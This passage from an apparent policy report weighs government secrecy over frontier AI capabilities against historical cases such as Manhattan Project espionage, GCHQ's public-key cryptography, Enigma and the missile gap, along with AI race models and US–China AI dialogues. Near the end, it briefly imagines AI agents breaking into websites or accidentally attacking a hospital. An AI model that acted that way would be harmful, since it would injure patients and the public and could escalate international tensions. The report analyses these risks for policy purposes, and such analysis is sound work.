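R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that Executive Order 14409 had explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing for frontier models. Yet when Lutnick lifted the controls, he announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Kessler told the House that developers who didn't follow the voluntary route now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A company that hears this from its regulator will probably treat the voluntary route as compulsory, and may hesitate to announce something that officials would rather keep quiet. Courts cannot easily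 review this pressure, because the company never receives an order to challenge.

The department has since written a general rule on remote access, but it covers chips and servers, not models. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), deleted the entry for model weights from the export-control list. The Biden administration had created that entry, and the Trump administration never enforced it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) casts doubt on the bureau's authority even over remote use of chips. To restrict another model, officials will probably have to send another private letter.

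### China and Britain

Chinese law gives the state much more control over news of security flaws. Under regulations in force since September 2021, a company that learns of a security flaw in its own product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. Researchers generally may not publish a flaw before a fix is available, and may not give unpublished details to foreigners other than the product's maker. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a serious flaw in Log4j, a logging program used worldwide, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains the program. The ministry suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company hadn't promptly reported the flaw to the ministry.

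These rules give makers time to repair their products, as supporters of delay want. They also give the Chinese state early knowledge of flaws that it could use for spying. Atlantic Council researchers reported in 2023 that the ministry shares the reports with bodies linked to China's intelligence service. A Chinese developer with a model as good as Mythos at finding flaws would have to report every flaw the model found in the developer's own products. American developers have no such general duty.

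Britain has had a voluntary system for limiting what the press publishes since 1912. A committee of officials and senior journalists issues standing notices that describe subjects on which editors should seek advice before publishing, such as military operations, weapons and intelligence work. An editor can ignore the advice without breaking any law, although the Official Secrets Act and other criminal laws still apply. When the first stories from Edward Snowden's leaked files appeared in June 2013, the committee reminded editors of the notices, and *The Guardian* went on publishing.

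The notices go to the media, so they would do little to stop a developer from announcing its own system. But their text is public, so readers can see what editors have been asked to be careful about and object to it. The White House's request to OpenAI was voluntary too, but the public first heard of it through a leak. A newspaper that refuses the committee's advice also risks less than an AI company that refuses the White House, because it doesn't need the government's goodwill to release its next edition.

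## How long a technical secret lasts

A government that can keep a technical secret, whether through legal power or with a company's help, gains from secrecy only until a rival has the same knowledge. The rival can get the secret from a spy or an employee, discover it independently, or work it out from signs the owner left visible. Vetting and locked rooms help mostly against spies, and do nothing to stop a scientist in another country who is close to making the same discovery.

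### What the Soviet Union took from Los Alamos

More than 100,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* (2018), and a handful of them gave the Soviet Union most of what it needed to copy the bomb. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*, Theodore Hall, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, began passing secrets at 19, before the better-known Klaus Fuchs did. Hall told the Soviets about implosion, which sets off a plutonium bomb by squeezing the metal with explosives.

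Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British delegation, knew more. In September 1945 he told his courier how much uranium-235 and plutonium the United States was producing and described ideas for better bombs. A month later, according to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*, Lavrenti Beria, who ran the Soviet bomb programme, received a detailed plan of the implosion bomb for his scientists to duplicate.

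Having several spies probably helped the Soviets trust the intelligence they received. Cook's *Radioactive Leak* reports that Beria had suspected the first reports, in 1941, were a trick to lure the Soviet Union into an expensive dead end. One informant could hardly have settled that doubt, but Fuchs and Hall worked separately, so Moscow could compare their accounts.

Most American legislators knew far less about the Manhattan Project than the Soviet government did. A historian says in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* that only seven or eight members of Congress knew about $800 million that congressional leaders secretly passed for it. When Speaker Sam Rayburn caught one of those members talking to a reporter, he told the reporter that a good American wouldn't write the story.

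Robert Patterson (1945), the under secretary of war, described in a memo how he had dealt with three congressmen on the subcommittees that approved the project's funding. One of them, Albert Engel, was upset that the War Department had refused to give him any details. Patterson told all three that he didn't know the nature of the project himself, but that it was the department's "most secret and most important project". He also scolded Engel for dictating a letter about it to a stenographer.

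On 10 April 1945, Moscow sent its New York station a message that praised Fuchs's information, including details of how the bomb's explosives worked, and asked for more. President Roosevelt died two days later. Harry Truman, who had been vice president since January, got a briefing on the project only after he became president.

Most estimates of the time espionage saved are around two years. The Federation of American Scientists gives that figure for the Western informants together, while History Revealed's *Klaus Fuchs* calls two years a conservative estimate for Fuchs alone. MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*, a blog post by a company that sells jet flights, says historians credit the spies with one to two years. All are guesses about what would have happened without the spies.

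The United States first tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed on 29 August 1949. If spying saved the Soviets two years, perfect security would have extended the American monopoly from about four years to about six. Stolen plans couldn't have saved more time because the Soviets still had to find uranium and build reactors. They could also learn some things from the Smyth Report, the American government's account of the project, published in August 1945.

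A stolen plan can also be wrong. Fuchs attended a Los Alamos conference on the hydrogen bomb in 1946 (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025), but Hans Bethe later judged that what Fuchs knew about that weapon was largely mistaken. Someone who steals an AI method runs a similar risk, because its owner may be about to abandon it. Stolen weights, however, work as they are, and a thief with enough chips doesn't need to build anything equivalent to a reactor. The weights could therefore save a rival more time than Fuchs's plans saved Stalin.

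American officials learned of the loss late. Weeks before the Soviet test, the CIA published mid-1953 as the "most probable date" for a Soviet bomb, according to MiGFlug. The biologist Max Perutz recalled in the London Review of Books' *Klaus Fuchs* that he and his colleagues had believed Stalin first heard of the bomb from Truman in August 1945. For several years, the Soviet government had information that American officials were still keeping from Congress and the public.

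### The same cipher, found twice

Nobody stole Britain's discovery of public-key cryptography. American academics found it again without knowing that a British agency had got there first.

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. James Ellis worked at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, at a time when the armed forces struggled to manage huge quantities of keys. Like everyone else, he assumed that shared keys were necessary. Then he read a wartime report from the Bell telephone company, which proposed that the person *receiving* a call should add noise to the line and subtract it afterwards. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalls that the report led him to ask whether a similar method could protect written messages.

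One night in bed, he took only a few minutes to prove that this was possible. He set out the proof in an internal report in January 1970.

Ellis was weak in number theory, so he left others to find a practical method. Clifford Cocks found one in November 1973. The recipient picks two large prime numbers and sends out only their product, N. The sender writes the message as a number M, raises it to the power N, divides by N and sends the remainder. Anyone who knows the two primes can easily recover M, but an eavesdropper who has only N would have to factor it, which is impractical if the primes are large enough. A couple of months later Malcolm Williamson found a different scheme.

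Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed the general idea openly in June 1976, almost six and a half years after Ellis. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT published their system, RSA, in April 1977, about three years and four months after Cocks. Cocks's method is a special case of RSA. The US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* says that Diffie and Hellman did not know about the British work.

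GCHQ still said nothing for 20 years. Ellis wrote his history in 1987, but the agency gave it a low classification and kept it internal. It published the history in December 1997, shortly after Ellis died. The agency's explanation, reproduced in Gutmann's *UK spooks invent RSA, DH in 1973* (1997), was that it now had a wider public role and wanted to be more open, and that Cocks was about to speak at a conference. According to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*, Diffie had heard hints in the early 1980s from remarks by Bobby Inman, the former NSA director, and he accepted the British claim.

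Ellis wrote that cryptographers normally reveal a secret only once it is clear that "no further benefit can be obtained from continued secrecy". Under that rule, an agency can keep something secret for decades after its rivals know it, simply because nobody has shown that secrecy no longer helps.

The secret lasted three to six years at a time when few people outside government worked on ciphers. Far more people now look for better ways to train AI, and their employers pay them to find the same methods. A useful training method would probably stay secret for less time than Cocks's cipher did.

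### Noticing a silence

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from Western journals. He guessed that the scientists were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. This report's only source for that story is MiGFlug, but the silence in the journals is well documented. Bernstein's *Secrets* describes how the discoverers of plutonium submitted two letters to the *Physical Review* after their discovery in December 1940, but the details were not published until after the war.

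Flyorov could infer from the missing papers that the Americans took the idea of a bomb seriously, though not how to build one. That was useful to a government deciding whether to pay for its own project. His letter probably wasn't decisive, because Soviet spies had been sending reports since 1941, but it supported the same conclusion.

Physicists' silence was informative because they had been publishing so much on the subject. AI developers already keep most of their methods secret, so a rival learns little when a company withholds one more. The rival would learn more from a sudden change, such as a company no longer announcing models, or well-known researchers all ceasing to speak at conferences in the same month. A government that wants to hide a breakthrough would therefore do better not to change how the company behaves in public.

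### Why the Enigma secret held

Britain hid the fact that it had broken Enigma, the German military's cipher machine, from Germany until the end of the Second World War and from most of the public until 1974. Polish mathematicians had first broken Enigma in 1932, and they shared their methods with Britain and France in 1939. The secret lasted even though many people knew it, as around 10,000 people worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, by 1945.

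The secret lasted partly because the British limited who could read the decoded messages. Before attacking a convoy, they also often sent a reconnaissance plane for the Germans to see, so that they would think the plane had found the convoy. German officers investigated their losses several times, but they trusted their cipher machine and blamed spies or radar instead.

No competing team was likely to publish the discovery, either. Only Germany could have ended the advantage, by finding the weakness in its own machine and fixing it. It nearly did so by accident in February 1942, when its navy added a fourth rotor to the Enigma machines on its Atlantic submarines. The British could not read the submarines' messages again until December.

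Britain kept the secret from Germany but not from the Soviet Union, its ally. John Cairncross, one of the spies who told Moscow about the atomic project, worked at Bletchley Park for part of the war and passed decoded messages to the Soviets.

The United States never tried Hall because the government would have had to reveal in court that it could read Soviet cables, as Gusterson (2023) explains. Moscow probably knew this already by the time the FBI questioned him in 1951. British intelligence had told one of its officers, Kim Philby, about the codebreaking in 1949, and Philby was a Soviet spy.

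An AI training method is not very similar to Enigma, because rivals have strong reasons to look for the method themselves. A government's knowledge of a flaw in a rival's model is a closer comparison. The flaw remains useful to the government until the rival finds and repairs it.

### How often someone else finds a software flaw

The best measurements of rediscovery come from software flaws. Intelligence agencies keep some flaws secret so they can use them to break into computers, but others may find the same flaws. Two 2017 studies estimated that risk and got quite different answers.

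In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report from the think tank RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied more than 200 exploits, which are pieces of code that use a flaw to attack a computer. The exploits came from a private group that RAND calls BUSBY and covered 2002 to 2016. Outsiders found and disclosed 0.87% of the flaws in the group's stockpile in a typical 90 days, 5.76% in a typical year, and 40% over the whole 14 years. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average, though a quarter lasted less than about 18 months.

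Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted how often two parties separately reported the same serious flaw to a software maker. They found that 12.7% of 2,679 flaws had at least one duplicate report. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for the Android phone system. These figures come from the paper's October revision. Herr and Schneier (2017) had admitted in *What You See Is What You Get* that the July version mistakenly counted some duplicates generated by one person or by Google's own testing software.

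The results differ partly because the studies measured different things. Ablon and Bogart measured how often a flaw in a private stockpile became public, while Herr and colleagues measured how often two people report the same flaw, even if neither was looking for something an agency could use. The studies also covered different flaws. BUSBY's researchers chose theirs for use in attacks, and Ablon and Bogart suggest that people who search by hand often find different flaws than automatic testing does.

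Both methods miss some rediscoveries. If a Chinese agency found one of BUSBY's flaws and kept quiet, the rediscovery would not appear in RAND's data. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that the dataset was small and might be unusual, and that the study addressed a slightly different question from the one that most concerns critics of stockpiling. Herr and colleagues could count duplicates only until the software maker released a fix, since few people report a flaw after that. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, an executive at Exodus, which sells exploits, said that in his experience the average life was closer to one year.

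Rediscoveries also tend to come soon after the first discovery. More than 60% of those in Chrome and Android came within about a month of the first report. Heartbleed, a flaw in software that protected much of the web's traffic, went unnoticed for years until a Google researcher and a Finnish company found it within days of each other in 2014. An agency that has kept a flaw secret for a long time can't assume it will stay secret for much longer. Thieves can also take the secret, as they took EternalBlue, a Windows exploit, from the NSA.

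These figures all date from when people did most of the searching with much weaker tools. If several companies now run similar AI models over the same software, the models will probably find many of the same flaws. Rediscovery rates from 2017 are therefore more likely to be too low than too high for 2026.

### How far behind the other AI developers are

The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In October 2025 it had estimated that open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by an average of about three months. Nearly all the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, so the difference between the two estimates shows how much the measured lag depends on how it is calculated.

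Both figures compare public models. If the leading American companies withhold their best systems for months, the actual gap could be larger. A seven-month lag also doesn't show that any particular secret lasted seven months, because the follower may have learned the method at once and waited for chips, or caught up with a different method. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists how to measure the American lead among the problems researchers still have to solve.

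The method behind OpenAI's o1 is easier to date. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and hid most of the reasoning from users. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, with its weights and a paper on how it was trained. Mark Chen, a senior OpenAI researcher, said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. R1 came out about four months after the public learned of o1, although OpenAI had been working on o1 for longer.

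OpenAI also said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on its models' answers, so the case may involve imitation as well as rediscovery. Anthropic made a more detailed accusation in February 2026, saying that DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic competes with these developers and campaigns for tighter chip controls. If its account is right, Chinese developers have already used distillation on a large scale.

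The evidence of ordinary theft is firmer. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. While involved with companies in China, he had copied more than 1,000 files about Google's AI chips and the software that runs its data centres. The files described equipment and methods but did not include a model's weights.

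Weights can leak too. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them online. Meta had sent out many copies, but a company that keeps its weights on its own machines can slow a theft by limiting outgoing traffic, because the files are so large. If the weights take up a terabyte and the limit is one megabyte a second, a thief needs more than 11 days to copy them. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had introduced limits of this kind.

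Training methods will probably leak faster than model weights, as Lifland and colleagues also expect. A method may be simple enough to explain in a short conversation, and employees who change jobs take it with them. California, where most of the leading American developers are based, generally doesn't let employers forbid staff from joining a competitor. Rivals can also discover a method themselves, but nobody will independently arrive at the same trillion numbers that make up a model's weights. Barnett and Scher treat protecting methods and protecting weights as separate problems and offer no finished solution to either.

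### The odds of keeping a secret

If a secret has the same chance, p, of being lost each year, its chance of surviving for t years is (1 − p) raised to the power t. For three months, t is 0.25.

| Chance of loss in a year | Survives three months | Survives one year | Survives three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.76% (RAND's yearly figure for software flaws) | 99% | 94% | 84% |
| 21.9% (the duplicate rate for Android flaws) | 94% | 78% | 48% |
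| 50% (illustrative) | 84% | 50% | 13% |
| 80% (illustrative) | 67% | 20% | 1% |

The first two rows use rates for software flaws, and nobody has measured the rate for AI methods. In practice, the chance of loss also jumps when a new tool appears or when many people start looking in the same place, as the near-simultaneous discoveries of Heartbleed suggest.

A secret also has to survive all three dangers. Suppose that each year there is a 20% chance that somebody steals a training method, a 50% chance that a rival discovers it and a 10% chance that somebody infers it from outside signs. If these risks are independent, the method has a 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 36%, chance of staying secret for a year. At the same yearly rates, it has a 77% chance of lasting three months and about a 5% chance of lasting three years.

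If the government took over security and stopped theft completely, the chance of the secret lasting a year would rise only to 45%, and the chance of it lasting three years to 9%, because rivals would still be searching for it. The same measures would do much more for weights, which rivals can't rediscover. If theft were the only danger and its yearly chance were still 20%, weights would have about an even chance of staying secret for three years, and perfect security would make that a certainty.

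With the same invented numbers, the method would have a 92% chance of staying secret for the 30 days of early access in Executive Order 14409, and a 60% chance of staying secret for the six months that Aschenbrenner wants a leading country to be able to spend on safety.

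## Whether secrecy makes an international race more or less dangerous

Keeping a secret for even a few months can change how a rival behaves in that time. Supporters of government control say secrecy keeps the rival from panicking, while supporters of openness say it makes the rival assume the worst. Researchers have modeled how competitors behave when they don't know who is ahead, and the early Cold War shows how two governments actually behaved.

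### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

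A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds, the first team gets 1 minus its "enmity". At enmity 0, teams don't care who wins, and at enmity 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, capability mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

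Suppose there are two teams, with enmity 1 and µ equal to 2. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, each has a 50% chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety from 1 to 0.9 raises that chance to about 55%. But its AI would then fail one time in ten, so its chance of winning with an AI that doesn't fail drops slightly, to 49%. Both teams therefore keep full precautions, and the risk of disaster is zero.

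If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team realises that it will probably lose unless it takes risks. In equilibrium, where neither team can do better by changing its choice alone, each sets its safety at half its capability. The stronger team wins, and its safety averages two-thirds, so the risk of disaster is one-third.

If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. If the capabilities are 1.5 and 1.2, the trailing team could score 1.2 by abandoning all precautions. The leader must then keep its safety level down to 0.3 to stay ahead, and the risk is 70%. If the capabilities are 1.9 and 0.4, the leader can take full precautions and still win. The average risk over all possible pairs is 42%.

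The table gives the risk of disaster for this race and two others, using the paper's formulas.

| Race | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The first row matches the paper's summary that danger rises as teams learn more. The third row is an exception that the paper mentions only later. When enmity is low and risk-taking matters more than ability, publishing everyone's capabilities is safer than letting each team know only its own. The paper also says that private information is safer at enmity 1, but its formulas give the same risk for both cases if µ is 1 or less.

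Governments can no longer choose the safest case in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which no team knows its own capabilities or its rivals'. They thought AI research resembled this case in 2013, when nobody knew how hard the problem was. A developer today has test scores and knows roughly what its system can do, so a government can only decide whether rivals know it too. With five teams in the model, that decision makes almost no difference to the risk, and reducing the number of teams would help far more.

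The model also treats enmity as fixed, whatever the teams hide from each other. According to a footnote, secrecy can get in the way of trust, which could reverse the result. If publishing capabilities also cut enmity from 1 to 0.5 in the first race, the risk would be 23%, compared with 33% under secrecy. Nobody has measured how much openness changes enmity between the United States and China.

### When information makes a race safer

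*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, allows for luck, so that a team with a small lead is more likely to win but may still lose. In their account, competitors have more reason to cut precautions when they learn that they are close and less when they learn that they are far apart, so disclosure should make a close race more dangerous and a lopsided one safer. The danger also depends on how much a small lead improves the chance of winning, since a team has little reason to take risks for an advantage that rarely decides the race.

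*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind makes a competitor less careful. This casts some doubt on the hope that a government could make its rival give up by announcing a large lead. The rival might take more risks instead.

The effect of an announcement also depends on its content. One version of the model in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) assumes that a dangerous technology keeps creating risk after companies stop improving it. In that case, competitors slow down only if they expect the risk to grow as the technology advances. If the risk is already high and won't get much worse, they have "nothing left to lose" and keep going. A public warning that existing AI is very dangerous might therefore do less to slow a race than evidence that the next system would be much worse.

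Armstrong's model and Emery-Xu's both leave out several things that worry governments. Teams can't steal or copy each other's work, sabotage a rival or negotiate a halt, and voters have no influence over what a team does. Disclosure in these models reveals how capable a team is but not its methods, so the models don't cover announcements that would make a rival more capable by teaching it how to catch up.

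### Showing a secret weapon

A military capability that nobody knows about can't deter anyone. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) begins with Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a device that will automatically destroy the world if anyone attacks, but hasn't yet told the Americans. An American general orders an attack, which sets off the device.

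A government that reveals a secret capability gives its rival a chance to counter it. Green and Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal* that states are more likely to reveal a capability if they could replace it and if they doubt that the rival could find an effective countermeasure. In 1986, for example, the US Navy published a strategy of hunting Soviet submarines early in a war, but it did not disclose exactly how it found them.

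A government can also reveal just enough to mislead. Mahnken notes in *Selective Disclosure* that a partial disclosure can make competitors spend money defending themselves against something they don't fully understand. This may be a useful way to use up a rival's military budget, but it is unlikely to calm an AI race, since the rival might spend the money on a larger training run.

A government with an AI system that finds software flaws should treat disclosing the flaws differently from disclosing the system. If the government demonstrates a flaw, the rival will repair it, and the government can no longer use it. But if the system finds new flaws every week, the government can reveal one to prove that the system exists, and the rival still won't know which flaws to repair next.

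Software can also be copied, which makes some demonstrations much riskier than others. Even letting foreign experts question the system would expose it to distillation. Showing the results of its work, such as a list of flaws that have already been repaired, would be safer. *Correspondence* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020) addresses the related problem of secret technologies spreading to other countries.

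A display of strength can also backfire by provoking the kind of sabotage that "Superintelligence Strategy" predicts.

### Why inspection can be dangerous

Governments could try to agree on limits instead of guessing about each other, but each would want to check that the other was complying. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why such attempts often fail even when both sides would benefit. Inspections have to reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state could use what it learns to attack or to build better weapons.

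In one model, one state may secretly arm while the other watches it. If the watching state's spies and satellites are good enough to deter cheating, the two can make a deal without inspections. If they aren't, a deal needs inspections that the arming state considers safe. Suppose that deterring cheating would take a 70% chance of detection each year, but that any inspection regime with more than a 60% chance would reveal too much about the arming state's defences. Then no level of inspection is acceptable to both sides, and they go on arming or fight.

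In the model, a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether the state was arming, however tempting it was to cheat. Distrust alone therefore can't explain the failure of arms control.

Coe and Vaynman's starkest example is Iraq, which by 1996 had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes but meant to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it thought the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never convinced Washington that the programmes had ended, which contributed to the invasion of 2003. Coe and Vaynman find a similar problem between the world wars, when Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The great powers did agree to limit large warships, because spies could count them without the owning country's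 permission.

Some features of AI are easy to inspect, and others are very hard. Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships because they are not large physical objects and are difficult to tell from civilian software. They make a similar comparison between producing the material for nuclear bombs, which happens slowly and visibly at a few large plants, and turning that material into weapons, which a state could do quickly at any of many military bases.

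Training a frontier model is more like producing bomb material, because it needs a large data centre that uses a great deal of electricity. Running a finished model is more like making the weapons. Its owner can copy it to another building, so an inspector who finds no forbidden model in one data centre learns nothing about the others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) adds that states don't want arms control to restrict valuable civilian uses. The same model might both write tax letters and plan a cyberattack.

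An agreement to limit the number or size of data centres might need few inspections. An agreement about what models may do would require inspectors to examine the software, the training data or the instructions that users send. The same machines might also hold the model's weights, a company's trade secrets and the plans of its military customers. An inspector who secretly copied the weights for a rival government would do more damage than one who memorised the layout of a missile base.

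### Bohr and the Franck Report

In 1944 Niels Bohr asked Britain and the United States to tell Stalin about the atomic bomb. He wanted them to reveal the project's existence before they used the bomb, and to begin discussing international control, without explaining how to build the weapon. Winston Churchill dismissed the idea when he met Bohr in May. President Roosevelt was friendlier in August, but a month later he and Churchill signed a memo rejecting any announcement aimed at international control. They also called for inquiries to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

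Stalin already had reports on the atomic bomb project from his spies. Telling him officially would have revealed very little, whereas he could tell from their silence that his allies were hiding it. When President Truman finally mentioned a powerful new weapon to Stalin in July 1945, Truman gave no details and didn't raise the question of international control.

In June 1945, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory argued in the Franck Report that the United States couldn't rely on secrecy for long because scientists in other countries knew the basic physics. They thought a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for an international agreement on nuclear weapons and start an arms race immediately. They proposed demonstrating the bomb to United Nations representatives in a desert or on a barren island.

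The scientists said this advice depended on the chances of an agreement. If the government thought international control was impossible, they wrote, it should delay revealing the bomb for as long as it could and use the time to extend its lead. They considered openness worthwhile only as part of an attempt to avoid the race. Within days, a panel of senior scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, told the government that they saw no acceptable alternative to using the bomb militarily.

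The Franck Report's forecast was partly accurate. It expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after Hiroshima. Two weeks after the attack, Stalin had set up a committee with sweeping powers to speed up the Soviet project.

Bohr's plan might still have failed. Stalin might have accepted the information and built the bomb anyway. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority with the right to inspect nuclear plants, but it wanted to keep its own bombs until the controls were in place. The Soviet government refused. Inspectors would have travelled around a closed country that was still rebuilding after the war, which is the kind of exposure Coe and Vaynman describe.

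Bohr tried again with an open letter to the United Nations in June 1950, calling for information to move freely between countries. By then both sides had the bomb, and the Korean War began about two weeks later.

### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American spy planes had photographed only part of the country, so analysts had to estimate how many missiles the factories *could* make. In 1958 they thought the Soviets might have 500 long-range missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

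American satellites began sending back photographs in August 1960. By September 1961, intelligence analysts had cut their estimate of Soviet missile launchers to between 10 and 25. The true number was probably below ten, and the United States was far ahead.

Secrecy made the Soviet Union look stronger than it was, and the United States armed itself against Soviet missiles that didn't exist. It eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary who oversaw much of the expansion, said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. This is good evidence that a country that knows little about a rival's plans may assume the worst.

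But better information didn't stop the build-up. McNamara had told reporters as early as February 1961 that there was no missile gap, and the Kennedy administration expanded its missile forces anyway. Politicians had promised more missiles and the air force wanted them, so both had other reasons to continue.

Disclosure also hurt the weaker side, the Soviet Union. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, publicly described how large the American nuclear advantage was. A year later Khrushchev was secretly putting missiles in Cuba. Historians disagree about his motives, which included protecting Cuba, but many think he was also trying to make up for his shortage of long-range missiles. In 1955 he had refused President Eisenhower's proposal to let each country photograph the other from the air, which could have exposed Soviet weakness.

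Satellites later made agreement easier by letting the United States and the Soviet Union count each other's missile launchers from space. The two countries could then limit launchers without inspectors, and they did so in the SALT I agreement of 1972. Coe and Vaynman include this among the deals that became possible when a state could check compliance by itself.

A satellite can find an AI data centre and help estimate its power use, but it can't show what the models inside can do. Outsiders have to judge the models' abilities from public releases, leaks and the companies' own claims. American officials could overestimate a hidden Chinese system as badly as they overestimated Soviet missiles, and Chinese officials could make the same mistake about an American one. An assessment by testers whom both governments trusted might reduce that risk, though the weaker side could also learn from it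 exactly how far behind it was.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed to share

In September 2026, American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI under their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", its name for talks on AI, and a separate channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the next exchange was due by November.

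The communication channel that the US and China agreed on for AI incidents is supposed to keep serious ones from escalating. But the announcement gave no start date and didn't settle which incidents count or what each side must disclose, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely trigger for using the channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo pointed out that each government would first have to require its own companies to report such incidents, and that both would then have to agree on a threshold for telling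 the other.

In principle, this kind of exchange avoids some of the dangers in the race models, because an incident report needn't reveal who is ahead. If an AI agent attacks a Chinese hospital by accident, an early call from the US government could stop the Chinese government from mistaking it for an act of war. But the report might reveal something about the agent's abilities. A government might also not report an incident that made its best system look dangerous or impressive. Triolo thought the channel would last only if both sides protected sensitive information.

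In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Good test methods could help both countries find dangerous faults, but Bessent didn't promise to share results for particular models.

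Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of the talks, reported in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, included a promise of more cooperation on AI. The next day, Bessent said on American television that the presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He called the agreement one of the main achievements of the trip.

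VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the pledge doesn't appear in any written statement from the meeting. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Monitoring would be difficult even if both governments wanted it, because a missile launched by a person looks the same from space as one launched by software. Inspectors could tell the difference only by examining command systems that neither military would show them.

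China and the United States had confirmed their next AI dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the talks as due that month. There is no confirmation that they took place.

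## Whether delaying a release protects anyone

Governments also delay releases to protect people from criminals and spies who would misuse a new capability. A delay works if defenders get the capability and fix weaknesses before attackers get it through the release, theft or another developer. If defenders can't use the time, or attackers already have something equivalent, the same attacks still happen, perhaps a little later.

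### What a month is worth

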